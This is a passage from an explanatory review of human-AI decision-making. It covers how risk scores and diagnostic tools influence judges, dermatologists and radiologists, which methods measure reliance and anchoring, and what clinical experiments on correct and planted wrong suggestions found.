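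A court that only wants to be right as often as possible has no obvious reason to care about this. One reason it might still care is that the law is also supposed to give people a reason to behave well. If the court will hold every spectator liable because of what the crowd did, buying a ticket doesn't protect a spectator from liability.

Critics of the distinction reply that a court which rejects a 99% probability but accepts a 90% one will make more mistakes than necessary. They can also point to DNA evidence, whose force depends on statistics about how rare a profile is. But a DNA profile from the scene would almost certainly not have matched the defendant if someone else had left it, so it passes the test that the crowd figure fails. The two proposals seem to explain our reluctance fairly well, but they don't show that acting on it would make a court more accurate.

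Bail is different because the judge is predicting what the defendant will do. A future crime has left no evidence yet, so a judge who insisted on evidence caused by the crime itself could never make a forecast, with or without a tool. Her own hunch that a defendant looks dangerous also depends on how similar people have behaved. And a judge who refuses bail, unlike a court that convicts, doesn't declare that the defendant has done anything.

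If the court detained all 100 older defendants with long records in the table, it would jail 65 people who would not have reoffended, and none of them could prove it. Using a score in sentencing is harder to defend than using it for bail, because the court has already established what the defendant did, and a score based on other people's later behaviour is no evidence of how serious his crime was. A judge who adds two years because of the score needs some justification other than that the defendant deserves them for his crime.

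Relying on a forecast can also wrong someone when better evidence is in plain view. Roth and Tolbert recount how a white woman at the historian John Hope Franklin's club in Washington handed Franklin, who was Black, her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so the statistics may have supported her assumption. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and Franklin did not. A judge who relies on a "high risk" label without reading the rest of the file makes a similar mistake.

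Most of the worry about bare statistics disappears in a clinic. A mole is already malignant or harmless, just as a spectator has already paid or not. The program reacts to a picture that would probably have looked different if the mole had been harmless. The doctor also relies on a bare statistic, the share of moles in her clinic that are malignant, and she would be foolish not to. She and the patient both want the most accurate answer they can get, and she isn't accusing the patient of anything.

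A hospital's interests and a patient's can differ when the hospital uses scores to allocate something scarce. Roth and Tolbert imagine a hospital that sends nurses to visit the patients with the highest predicted chance of readmission. A patient whose score is slightly too low for a visit can fairly ask why the hospital compared him with one group of people rather than another, especially if an equally accurate model would have put him on the list.

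## How to test whether a person has used the information

An output informs a decision only if it affects the decision through the doctor's beliefs, which a researcher can't observe. She can observe the tool's output, the doctor's decision and the biopsy result. She can compare the doctor's decisions with the best ones possible given the output, or change something about the output and check whether the decisions change as they should.

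### What an output is worth

To make that comparison, a researcher needs to know what using an output well would involve. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, define this using statistical decision theory. A mole is malignant or harmless, and the doctor starts with a prior, which is her initial probability that it is malignant. The output is a signal, meaning that it is correlated with whether the mole is malignant. An ideal doctor uses the signal to update her prior, then chooses the action with the best expected payoff. A scoring rule sets the payoff of each action if the mole is malignant and if it is harmless.

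The family doctor in the earlier example has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have cancer. Her program flags 45 of the cancers and 285 of the 950 harmless moles. Suppose missing a cancer is as bad as doing ten needless biopsies. Without the program, her best policy is to biopsy nobody, because missing 50 cancers is as bad as doing 500 needless biopsies, and biopsying everybody would mean 950. If she uses the program and biopsies only the flagged moles, she does 285 needless biopsies and misses five cancers, which together are as bad as 335 needless biopsies. The value of the information is the difference, 165 needless biopsies per 1,000 patients.

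If a missed cancer were only three times as bad as a needless biopsy, biopsying nobody would do as much harm as 150 needless biopsies, and biopsying the flagged moles would do as much as 300. She should then ignore the flag when deciding whether to biopsy, even though it raises the chance of cancer from 5% to 14%.

Hullman and colleagues want researchers to judge people's decisions against the best choice they could have made with the information they had, rather than by how the decision turned out. Taking an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain is a good decision even if it stays dry. They also want researchers to tell participants in advance how the scoring works. They examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in how people make decisions with AI, and only 10 had given participants enough information to work out the best choice. In the other 29, some of the apparent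 mistakes may have been sensible answers to an unclear question.

To account for what a person already knows, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines an output's marginal value as the best expected result she could get with the output and her own information, minus the best she could get with her own information alone. This value is never negative for an ideal user, who can always ignore the output. But real users can do worse with an informative output than without it, because they may count the same evidence twice.

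Suppose the family doctor notices that a mole is unusually dark and rightly raises her estimate from 5% to 14%. The program then flags the mole because of the same dark colour. She treats the flag as fresh evidence, triples the odds again and arrives at 32%. If she biopsies moles only above 25%, the flag has changed her decision by changing her belief. But it didn't support that belief, because she had already taken the colour into account, so it only caused her decision.

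In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure how much of an output's information people leave unused. They compare how well an ideal decision-maker could do knowing only a person's decision with how well he could do knowing the output too. If the person has fully used the output, it should add almost nothing. They applied the method to data from 5,524 people who had judged whether videos were fake. A program's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available in the task, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. When people could see the predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%.

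The users therefore failed to use much of the program's information. But *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which presents an earlier version of the approach, acknowledges that the comparison is with an ideal decision-maker. Perhaps no real person could have done nearly as well. The measure also can't detect a doctor who clicks "accept" without reading, because her decisions copy the output and so contain all of its information.

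### One hundred cases

A simpler measure is how often people agree with the tool, but it can be very misleading. Suppose a doctor and a tool each answer yes or no in the same 100 cases, without seeing each other's answers.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 55 | 15 |
| Doctor wrong | 25 | 5 |

Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 70 of 100 cases and a tool is right in 80, and they disagree in 40. She then sees the tool's answers and switches to them in 20 of those 40 cases. If she chooses the 20 at random, she will on average correct 12.5 errors and make 7.5 new ones, and end with 75 right answers. If she chooses carefully and 18 of the 20 switches are corrections, she will end with 86. Her final answers match the tool's in 80 cases either way, so her rate of agreement doesn't measure how well she chose.

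People who follow a tool equally often can differ widely in accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers a tool that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. These people could be right in every case if they reject only the tool's errors, or in just a third of cases if they reject only its correct answers.

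*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that the 60 cases in which the doctor and the tool agreed from the start don't show whether she relied on it. In some of them, the output may have made her more confident in an answer she didn't change.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore measure reliance only where the person and the tool disagree. In the example, reliance is 50%, because the doctor switches in 20 of 40 cases. They then separate the harm of relying too much or too little from the harm of following the tool in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

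Suppose the patients' files contain enough information to settle every disagreement. An ideal doctor would switch in exactly the 25 cases where only the tool is right, and would get 95 right answers. If she could switch only 20 times, she would get 90. Our doctor therefore loses five right answers by switching too rarely, whichever 20 cases she chooses. The rest of her shortfall is discrimination loss, which is 15 right answers if she chooses the cases at random and four if she chooses them carefully.

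The distinction can change what a study seems to show. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with a program's help, and the researchers suspected that participants had relied on it too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and agreed that reliance was too high, but found that this had hurt participants' performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the program's answers to the wrong questions.

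Files often don't contain enough to settle a disagreement. If our doctor can't tell who is right, she does best by following the tool in all 40 cases, which gives her 80 right answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure appropriate reliance, reports that many researchers define it as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. By that standard, she relies too much on the tool in the 15 cases where she gives up a right answer for a wrong one. Yet she couldn't have done better, and she has a good reason to follow the tool each time, because it is right in 25 of the 40 disagreements.

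Switching to the tool's answer doesn't prove that the output caused a decision without informing it. A doctor who always defers to the tool because of its track record gives the same 100 answers as a colleague who clicks "accept" without reading, so nobody can distinguish the two from those answers alone.

### Asking people what they believe

Researchers can ask participants for their opinion before and after showing them a tool's output. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) did this with members of the public in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*. Participants looked at pictures of skin lesions and said whether each was cancer and how confident they were. They then saw a program's suggestion and answered again. Because the researchers recorded confidence, they could detect an influence even when participants didn't change their answers.

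If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the "weight of advice", which is how far someone moves from their first answer toward the tool's. A judge who first puts the risk of a new arrest at 30%, sees a score of 50% and settles on 40% has moved halfway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the more common approach, counting whether people accept or reject an output, can't distinguish relying on the output from already agreeing with it.

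People may exaggerate their confidence, so researchers can pay them according to a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest estimates. One such rule deducts the square of the error. Someone who thinks the chance of cancer is 70% can expect to lose 0.21 points if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%.

If people answer honestly, we can also check whether their beliefs changed by the right amount. The family doctor should raise her estimate from 5% to 14% when her program flags a mole, assuming she knows its error rates and the flag is new evidence. If she stays at 5%, she has ignored the flag, and if she jumps to 60%, she has given it too much weight.

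A belief may change appropriately and still have no effect on the decision. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which participants read profiles of defendants, estimated each one's chance of re-arrest, and also predicted whether each would be re-arrested. The estimates didn't translate uniformly into predictions. Someone may act on a different belief from the one she reports, or repeat the number on the screen because she thinks the researchers want her to.

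Decisions also depend on how bad people think each mistake would be. Cao and colleagues found that participants tended to raise false alarms rather than miss cancers, and that their willingness to switch depended on their first answer. A person who refuses to change "cancer" to "harmless" may have fully considered the output and still think the remaining risk is too high.

Asking for a first opinion can also change the behavior the researchers are trying to observe. A participant who has to give an opinion before seeing the tool's output must look at the mole and think about it, while a doctor at the end of a long clinic might do neither.

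### Changing what people know about the tool

Someone who uses a tool's output as evidence should give it more weight when she learns that the tool is accurate, and none when she learns that it does no better than chance. Researchers can test this by showing everyone the same outputs but telling each group something different about the tool's accuracy. Cao and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, stating any accuracy made people rely on the tool more, even 50% on questions with two possible answers.

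That is hard to explain if people were using the output as evidence, since a coin toss would have been just as accurate. But some participants may not have believed the figure, or may have thought that a company willing to publish its error rate was probably trustworthy. The opposite result would also be hard to interpret. If people follow a tool more when they hear that it is 90% accurate, they are treating it as evidence in general, but they may still not have thought about the case in front of them.

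Researchers can also include outputs that they know to be wrong. If a doctor recognises a harmless mole on her own but calls it malignant when the tool does, the output caused her mistake. She may still have been thinking, because anyone who sensibly defers to a tool that is right 80% of the time will sometimes repeat its mistakes. A planted error is better evidence that she stopped thinking if the picture contains something that should have outweighed the output, such as a feature that dermatologists almost never see in cancers. However, researchers can't plant many errors without making the tool less accurate than they told participants it was.

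Researchers can also make an output, or part of one, uninformative. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from a language model. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict, while others also saw its verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed. Agreement between them was therefore no evidence that the overall verdict was right.

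Seeing the partial conclusions agree persuaded people anyway. Participants who could see the agreement followed correct verdicts 80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% for those who couldn't, but they rejected only 25.0% of wrong verdicts, compared with 37.5%. Their accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points because the verdicts were usually right and they followed more of them. Seeing the partial conclusions disagree made almost no difference to participants' behavior.

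So people can follow a tool more, and get more answers right, without getting better at spotting its mistakes. These participants may not have reasoned badly, though. They received no feedback and couldn't have known that the researchers had made agreement uninformative. In ordinary life, two sources that agree are usually more reliable than two that don't. By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, the participants lacked the information they needed to do better. However, both partial conclusions came from the same model, which could have made the same mistake twice, so agreement between them deserved less weight than agreement between two independent appraisers.

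Most of these experiments used members of the public, and some used invented tasks. Such tasks make it easier to control what participants know, but Lai and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real applications. A doctor may know much more about moles than a volunteer, and may worry more about a complaint.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their estimates near a number they have just seen, even if the number is irrelevant. Suppose a judge sees a risk score of 60%, thinks it is too high, and adjusts down to 50%. If she had seen 20%, she might have thought it too low and adjusted up to only 30%. If seeing "60" in the defendant's street address would have moved her estimate just as much as the score did, she hasn't treated the score as evidence about him.

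Anchoring can change a professional's estimate without her treating the score as evidence, so asking for her estimate before and after she sees the score may not reveal it. Telling her how accurate the tool is works better. If she is using the score as evidence, its effect should disappear once she learns that the tool prints random numbers, but an anchor may still affect her. A small remaining effect could also mean that she doesn't fully believe the researchers.

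Researchers can also vary when people see the program's assessment. Fogliato and colleagues showed some participants the assessment together with the defendant's profile, and had others make their own prediction first, then see the assessment and revise their prediction. They found no clear difference in accuracy or error rates. Guo and colleagues compared both groups with an ideal decision-maker and found that people who had predicted first relied on the program to a more appropriate degree, but were slightly worse at choosing which of its assessments to follow.

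This is weak evidence about judges, because the participants were recruited online. It also doesn't show that anchoring was responsible. People who have already given an answer may stick to it out of pride or a wish to be consistent, which would reduce the program's influence even if nobody anchors on its numbers. Adding a group that gives a first answer and then sees an irrelevant number would help separate the two explanations.

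Order matters for a more practical reason when a tool provides several pieces of information. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study in which participants saw the program's prediction and its explanation at separate stages. If they had seen both together, the researchers couldn't have told which one changed a participant's mind.

### When disagreeing with the tool costs more

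A recommendation can also change a decision by making the professional fear blame, as it did for the judge who worried about press criticism. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses this effect mathematically, and one of its examples is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant.

The judge can jail someone who would have caused no trouble, or release someone who goes on to commit a crime or miss court. If the first mistake does harm *a* and the second does harm *b*, she does best to jail a defendant only if his chance of causing trouble is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, the threshold is 25%.

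Now a tool recommends jail. If she releases him anyway and he commits a crime, she will have made the mistake against advice. McLaughlin and Spiess represent this as an extra penalty, *d*, which lowers her threshold to *a*/(*a* + *b* + *d*). If *d* is 6, the threshold falls to 10%. Suppose she puts his chance of causing trouble at 20%, after taking into account everything she knows, including what she learned about him from the recommendation. She sends him to jail, though she would have released him without the extra penalty.

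The extra penalty could come from an audit, a public backlash, or her own dread of having ignored a warning. It makes her follow the tool too often and fail to use information the tool lacks, such as how the defendant answered her questions in court. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some situations any recommendation, even an informative one, would lead to worse decisions than none. They suggest designing the tool to recommend the cautious option less often, or to display "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain.

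That paper didn't test the model on judges, but it suggests an experiment. Researchers could show every judge the same score, explain which scores lead the tool to recommend jail, and print the recommendation for only half of them. Those judges would learn nothing new from the printed recommendation. If they jailed more defendants than the others while giving the same estimates of risk, the recommendation would have influenced them without informing them. The researchers could then promise some judges that nobody else would see the recommendation. If the difference disappeared for those judges, fear of blame would be the most likely explanation.

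The experiment would show how a recommendation affects judges on average, but not whether a particular defendant went to jail because of it, since nobody can observe what the same judge would have decided without the recommendation.

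## What studies of clinicians show

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists the estimates of a program that was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists moved their own estimates toward the program's, but their diagnoses didn't improve on average because of how they combined the two.

### Radiologists with a better program

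The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients on a screen much like the one they use at work, and estimated how likely each patient was to have various diseases. They saw each X-ray either alone or with the program's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for the X-ray, none of which the program had. Some radiologists read the same patients with and without the program, so the researchers could measure how its output changed the radiologists' beliefs. Most of the diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers judged the estimates against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

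The radiologists made better diagnoses when they had the clinical history, which shows they could use extra information of a familiar kind. The program's probabilities improved their diagnoses when the program was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, but made them worse when the program was unsure or the radiologist was confident.

An ideal user never does worse with more information, so the radiologists must have been making mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues found that two kinds of mistake fit the data best. One is automation neglect, giving the program too little weight. By itself, this can't make decisions worse than they would be without the program. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a disease at 30%, and the right estimate after seeing the program's output is 60%, but she moves only to 45%. If 45% is enough to change her decision, 60% would have changed it too, so she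 was right to change it.

The other mistake is to treat the program's estimate as independent of the radiologist's, although both come from the same X-ray. This can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 5% of patients have the disease, a shadow on the X-ray makes the radiologist think the chance is 40%, and the program gives 20%. Since 20% is well above 5%, she takes it as further evidence of disease. If she gives it full weight as independent evidence, her estimate rises to 76%, and even at half weight it rises to 59%. But the program's estimate was based on the same shadow and was lower than hers, so she should probably have lowered hers to somewhere between 20% and 40%. This mistake may be why the program's less certain predictions did harm.

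If a radiologist acts on an estimate of 76%, the output has caused her decision without informing it, as the flag did for the family doctor who counted a mole's dark colour twice. The same program therefore seems to have informed radiologists' decisions about some patients and only caused their decisions about others, and the average result does not show the two effects separately.

Agarwal and colleagues don't say whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the program worked. If it was the latter, training might help. Until radiologists stop making these mistakes, the researchers would have either the radiologist or the program decide most cases alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol argued for a similar separation of roles in an editorial publicised by RSNA (2025), the radiologists' society. But Agarwal and colleagues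 also calculate that if radiologists combined the information correctly, many more patients would do best with a radiologist who could see the program's output. The program in the experiment dates from 2019. Automation neglect would do more harm with a better program, and the improvement wouldn't stop radiologists from counting the same evidence twice.

### Doctors with language models

Research on language models has found something similar, though it provides less evidence about what doctors believed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which doctors worked through written cases. Access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. A later trial, in which doctors received information about the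 patient in stages, found a modest improvement. GPT-4 is now old, and a newer model would probably do better alone. But if doctors don't use a good model's advice, a better model may only increase the amount of useful advice they miss.

Doctors can also follow a language model too readily. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice.

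These studies used invented or simulated cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, where some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers reasoned that if doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, their clinical notes would look different from those of doctors without it. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets of notes apart. The researchers also found no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans.

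The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors weren't adopting the chatbot's assessments directly. It does make wholesale copying unlikely, but we would expect the same result if the doctors had ignored the chatbot. The result is also compatible with the chatbot having informed them. If it persuaded a doctor to order a scan for one patient and skip a scan for another, both decisions would have changed but the number of scans would have stayed the same.

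### Seven diagnoses and four kinds of help

The best-known study of skin cancer tools is older. Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Each person diagnosed pictures of pigmented lesions, choosing from seven diagnoses, then saw some help and answered again. The help came in four forms:

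- the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- its probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar pictures that the network had found, with their known diagnoses
- the share of 511 earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis.

The network's seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The same network's single probability of malignancy and similar pictures didn't raise it at all. The probability of malignancy doesn't indicate which of several cancers a doctor is looking at. The similar pictures contained relevant information, but people needed about 16 seconds to use them instead of about five, and tended to stop looking at them over time.

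The average person who saw the seven probabilities didn't beat the network, although the result above has encouraged people to say that doctor and machine together beat either alone, as the commentary *Man, Machine, or Both?* does. Each batch of pictures contained equal numbers of the seven diagnoses, and on that basis the network was right about 77.7% of the time. Someone who always copied its top answer would have done as well as the average participant. Pooling the network's probabilities with the answers of many people did beat the network, by 81.0% to 76.9%.

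The circumstances in which people changed their minds are better evidence that the network informed them. Tschandl and colleagues used the time a person took to make a first diagnosis as a rough measure of confidence. People changed 37.5% of the diagnoses they weren't confident about, but only 14.7% of those they were confident about. They were more likely to switch when the network gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than it gave theirs. When they kept a diagnosis that the network didn't rank first, the network had usually ranked it second or third. People would behave this way if they were weighing the output against their own view, but not if they were just clicking through.

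Experts gained about 13 points when they were unsure and nothing when they were confident. The least experienced people tended to switch to the network's answer even when they were confident in their own. That may have been sensible, because a beginner's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

Even a well-calibrated number may not help if people can't interpret it. Cao and colleagues tested members of the public on skin lesions and found no significant benefit from replacing the program's raw confidence with a calibrated probability. Participants adjusted their reliance on the program better when they saw the calibrated figure as a frequency among similar cases. The experiment didn't include doctors, but some dermatologists may also have trouble interpreting probabilities.

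### Learning how good the program is

Doctors who treat outputs as evidence should follow a better program more often. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two versions of a program. The participants included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians, who diagnosed photographs, mostly of inflammatory skin diseases such as eczema and Lyme disease. They could name up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, then saw the program's suggestion if it wasn't already among them.

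Some physicians saw suggestions from a real program that was right 47% of the time. Others saw its suggestions after the researchers had secretly corrected many of the mistakes, raising its accuracy to 84%. The researchers didn't disclose either figure, but physicians learned the right answer after every picture.

On 236 of the pictures, the two versions made the same prediction. Dermatologists added the suggestion to their diagnoses 40% of the time when it came from the weaker version and 47% when it came from the better one. Primary care physicians did so 54% and 61% of the time. The pictures and suggestions were identical, so the difference must have come from what the physicians had learned about the program on other pictures. This is some of the clearest evidence that clinicians treat an output as information, though it doesn't prove that they thought hard about each patient.

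The physicians also resisted most wrong suggestions. They replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. They adopted wrong suggestions more often when all of their own diagnoses were wrong. In those cases, dermatologists made the wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis 10% of the time and primary care physicians 14%.

The program was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, but it helped primary care physicians less with dark skin. They were already less accurate on dark skin, and the weaker program widened the gap by five percentage points. The gap didn't widen significantly among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that the program prompted physicians to consider diseases they hadn't thought of, and that generalists knew too little about dark skin to rule out the wrong ones. If so, how much a suggestion informs a physician depends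 on what she already knows, even when the suggestion is equally reliable for every patient.

### Wrong suggestions

Other experiments with wrong suggestions had much worse results. In the best known, by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale of suspicion. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made them up. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the main results:

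| Experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The results are consistent with radiologists who deferred to the suggestions for a reason, as well as with radiologists who barely looked at the mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, so a radiologist who had agreed with all ten had some reason to doubt herself when she disagreed with the eleventh. Twelve of the next 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than she had been led to expect. The very experienced radiologists deferred less often, as we would expect if they had better evidence of their own to weigh against the suggestions.

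The table also compares right suggestions only with wrong ones, not with no suggestion. The cases a tool gets wrong may be hard for everyone, so physicians might do badly on them even without a suggestion. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, asked 69 physicians to diagnose chest X-rays, some with a program's diagnosis and some without. Physicians who saw the program's diagnosis were correct 64% of the time when it was right and 27% when it was wrong. Physicians who didn't see it were correct on only 24% of the cases the program got wrong. The wrong diagnoses did no measurable harm, but each physician read only a few X-rays of each kind, so the study could have missed a moderate harm.

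The wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study were not a real program's errors, so they did not necessarily fall on the hardest mammograms. Tschandl and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which 155 people answered before and after seeing the network's output. Where the network was right, the researchers secretly moved its highest probability to a random wrong diagnosis. The median person had gained 9.5 points in accuracy with genuine outputs but lost 6.3 points with the altered ones, and people at every level of experience were vulnerable to being misled.

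These losses prove that the outputs caused errors, but as Tschandl and colleagues point out, people must trust a tool to benefit from it, and that trust also exposes them to its faults. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the same pattern in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice made correct decisions much more likely, and incorrect advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved without advice.

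The physicians in Groh and colleagues' experiment may have resisted bad suggestions better because they had just written down their own diagnoses, knew that the program was imperfect, and learned the correct diagnosis after every picture. Doctors in ordinary clinics seldom learn it so quickly. If a dermatologist leaves a mole alone because the program classified it as harmless, she may not find out for years that the classification was wrong.

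### The order of the buttons

Groh and colleagues also found some of the clearest evidence that a tool can change decisions without informing them. After seeing the program's suggestion, physicians chose one of three buttons. One made the suggestion their leading diagnosis, another added it to their list, and the third left the list unchanged. The researchers reversed the order of the buttons for half the physicians.

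Putting the "leading diagnosis" button at the bottom of the three gave physicians no information about what was wrong with a patient's skin, but they chose that button nine percentage points less often and chose to add the suggestion to their list nine points more often. Their leading diagnoses were also less accurate, by 12 points among dermatologists and seven points among primary care physicians.

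But the order had no significant effect on whether physicians accepted the suggestion in some form. They may well have judged the suggestion plausible from what they saw in the photograph, with the screen layout then affecting how prominently they recorded it, so one click can involve both kinds of influence.

A red triangle that flagged likely abnormalities had a similar effect on vets. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. A program gave its confidence in each abnormality as a percentage and showed a red triangle when the figure was 60% or more.

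Eleven of the radiologists saw the program's output together with the X-ray. They reported the abnormality 20% of the time when the program's confidence was just under 60%, and 48% of the time when it was between 60% and 65%. A few points of confidence can't justify such a jump, so the triangle seems to have caused most of it.

The other eight radiologists made their own diagnoses before seeing the program's output, and their reports jumped too, from 25% to 40%. They almost never changed their minds afterwards, so the triangle can't explain most of their jump. The abnormalities just above the line were probably easier to see on the X-rays. If that explains this group's whole 15-point jump, the triangle accounts for about 13 of the 28 points in the group that saw everything at once.

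Those 13 points seem to reflect merely causal influence, because the radiologists could already see from the percentage whether it was above 60. They may not have known what a confidence of 62% meant, since according to the instructions it might not be a true probability. They could at least tell from the triangle that the makers considered the percentage high enough to matter. That would be a reason to take the triangle seriously, but it would hardly justify treating 59% and 61% so differently.

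The triangle had much less influence where mistakes were more serious. For abnormalities that needed immediate care, the radiologists agreed with the flags about equally often whether they saw the flags early or late (67% and 65%). For less urgent abnormalities, they agreed 76% of the time when they saw the flags early and 65% when they saw them late. The researchers thought the radiologists might have worked harder on the urgent abnormalities.

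### Who should go first

In the veterinary study, answering before they saw the program's output protected radiologists from being pushed by it but also kept them from being informed by it. The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the output, which was about 5% of the answers on which the program disagreed with them. The program was right 94% of the time and the radiologists were right 90% of the time, so they probably passed up many good corrections.

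Radiologists who saw everything at once were right 91% of the time. On the abnormalities experts agree about most easily, they did slightly better than the other group when the program was right (96% against 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few participants, these differences could easily be due to chance.

How often radiologists wanted a colleague's second opinion is more revealing. When radiologists who saw everything at once reported an abnormality that the program hadn't flagged, they wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the group that went first. For urgent abnormalities the figures were 22% and 9%. In these cases the program seems to have made them less sure of their diagnosis without changing it. This effect looks more like informing than anchoring does. The rates varied widely between individuals, and some never asked for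 a second opinion.

The radiologists' comments also suggest both kinds of influence. Some said the program made them look at the X-ray again to see whether they could find a reason for its result. Others complained of spending time searching for something they finally decided wasn't there. Both groups were checking the output against the X-ray, but only the first seems to have thought it worth the effort.

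### In the clinic

Researchers usually tell participants in experiments what a tool's output is supposed to mean, but doctors in a clinic may not know. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed the first 1,230 lesions that dermatologists saw after an AI assessment. The AI was very sensitive to skin cancer, but the diagnosis it gave the dermatologists matched the laboratory's final diagnosis only 28.6% of the time.

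Part of the reason may be that the program is designed to err on the side of caution. The researchers describe a lesion that the program rates as 95% likely to be a harmless mole and 5% likely to be a melanoma. The program may still print "melanoma" to avoid missing a cancer. The dermatologist can't see the 5%. If she takes the label as the most likely diagnosis, she will be far too worried, and the output will have caused her belief without supporting it. Each British hospital trust can also adjust how cautious the program is, so a dermatologist who changes jobs may need to learn what the same label means in her new clinic.

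Experiments leave out other features of a working clinic. *Man, Machine, or Both?* points out that the photographs in most skin studies show lesions that somebody has already selected and diagnosed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that researchers who studied a program for diabetic eye disease in working clinics found that its performance depended on staff roles, the surroundings and the patients' experience. If a clinic's routine prevents a doctor from getting a usable output, the program can't inform her.

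Tschandl and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice by showing 11 doctors at their Vienna hospital the records of patients those doctors had already treated, without telling them so. When the doctors saw the network's probabilities, they switched from removal to monitoring for seven of 45 harmless lesions, and their rate of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. This is encouraging, but doctors might change some of their decisions on a second look even without a program. The study also included only lesions that had been removed, so a second look had little chance of leading to more surgery.

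### Effects without an output

A tool can also change decisions about patients whose cases it never analyses. Tschandl and colleagues noticed that when their network recognised actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by long sun exposure, it relied unusually heavily on the skin around the patch. They guessed that it was detecting sun damage there, which doctors tend to overlook because they concentrate on the lesion. They taught 189 medical students to look for this damage, and the students' accuracy on actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, although they diagnosed without seeing the network's output.

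The students had learned something true about a disease and could apply it to any patient. The network had informed medicine in a broad sense, but it produced no output that could have informed any of these decisions.

Relying on a program for several years to examine lesions closely could also make a doctor worse at doing it herself. If the program fails one day and she misses a melanoma she would once have caught, the program has contributed to her mistake without giving her any output. This influence would be merely causal, and it would be hard to detect because nothing on the screen that day would explain it.

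Most of the experiments above couldn't detect such an effect, because they compare a doctor's decisions with and without a program over a short period. They could also make the program look better than it is. If a doctor's unaided accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70% and the program brings her back to 80%, an experiment will show a gain of ten points, although the program has only made up for the skill she lost. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to measure doctors' unaided accuracy before they start using the program and again some time later. They would also have to check that the later patients weren't harder to diagnose, or the doctors busier.

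## What studies of judges show

When a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody can observe whether he would have stayed out of trouble if released. By contrast, a doctor who removes a mole learns from a laboratory test whether it was harmless. The missing information about jailed defendants makes it difficult to find out whether a risk score improved a judge's decisions, and even harder to find out whether it informed them.

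### Missing outcomes

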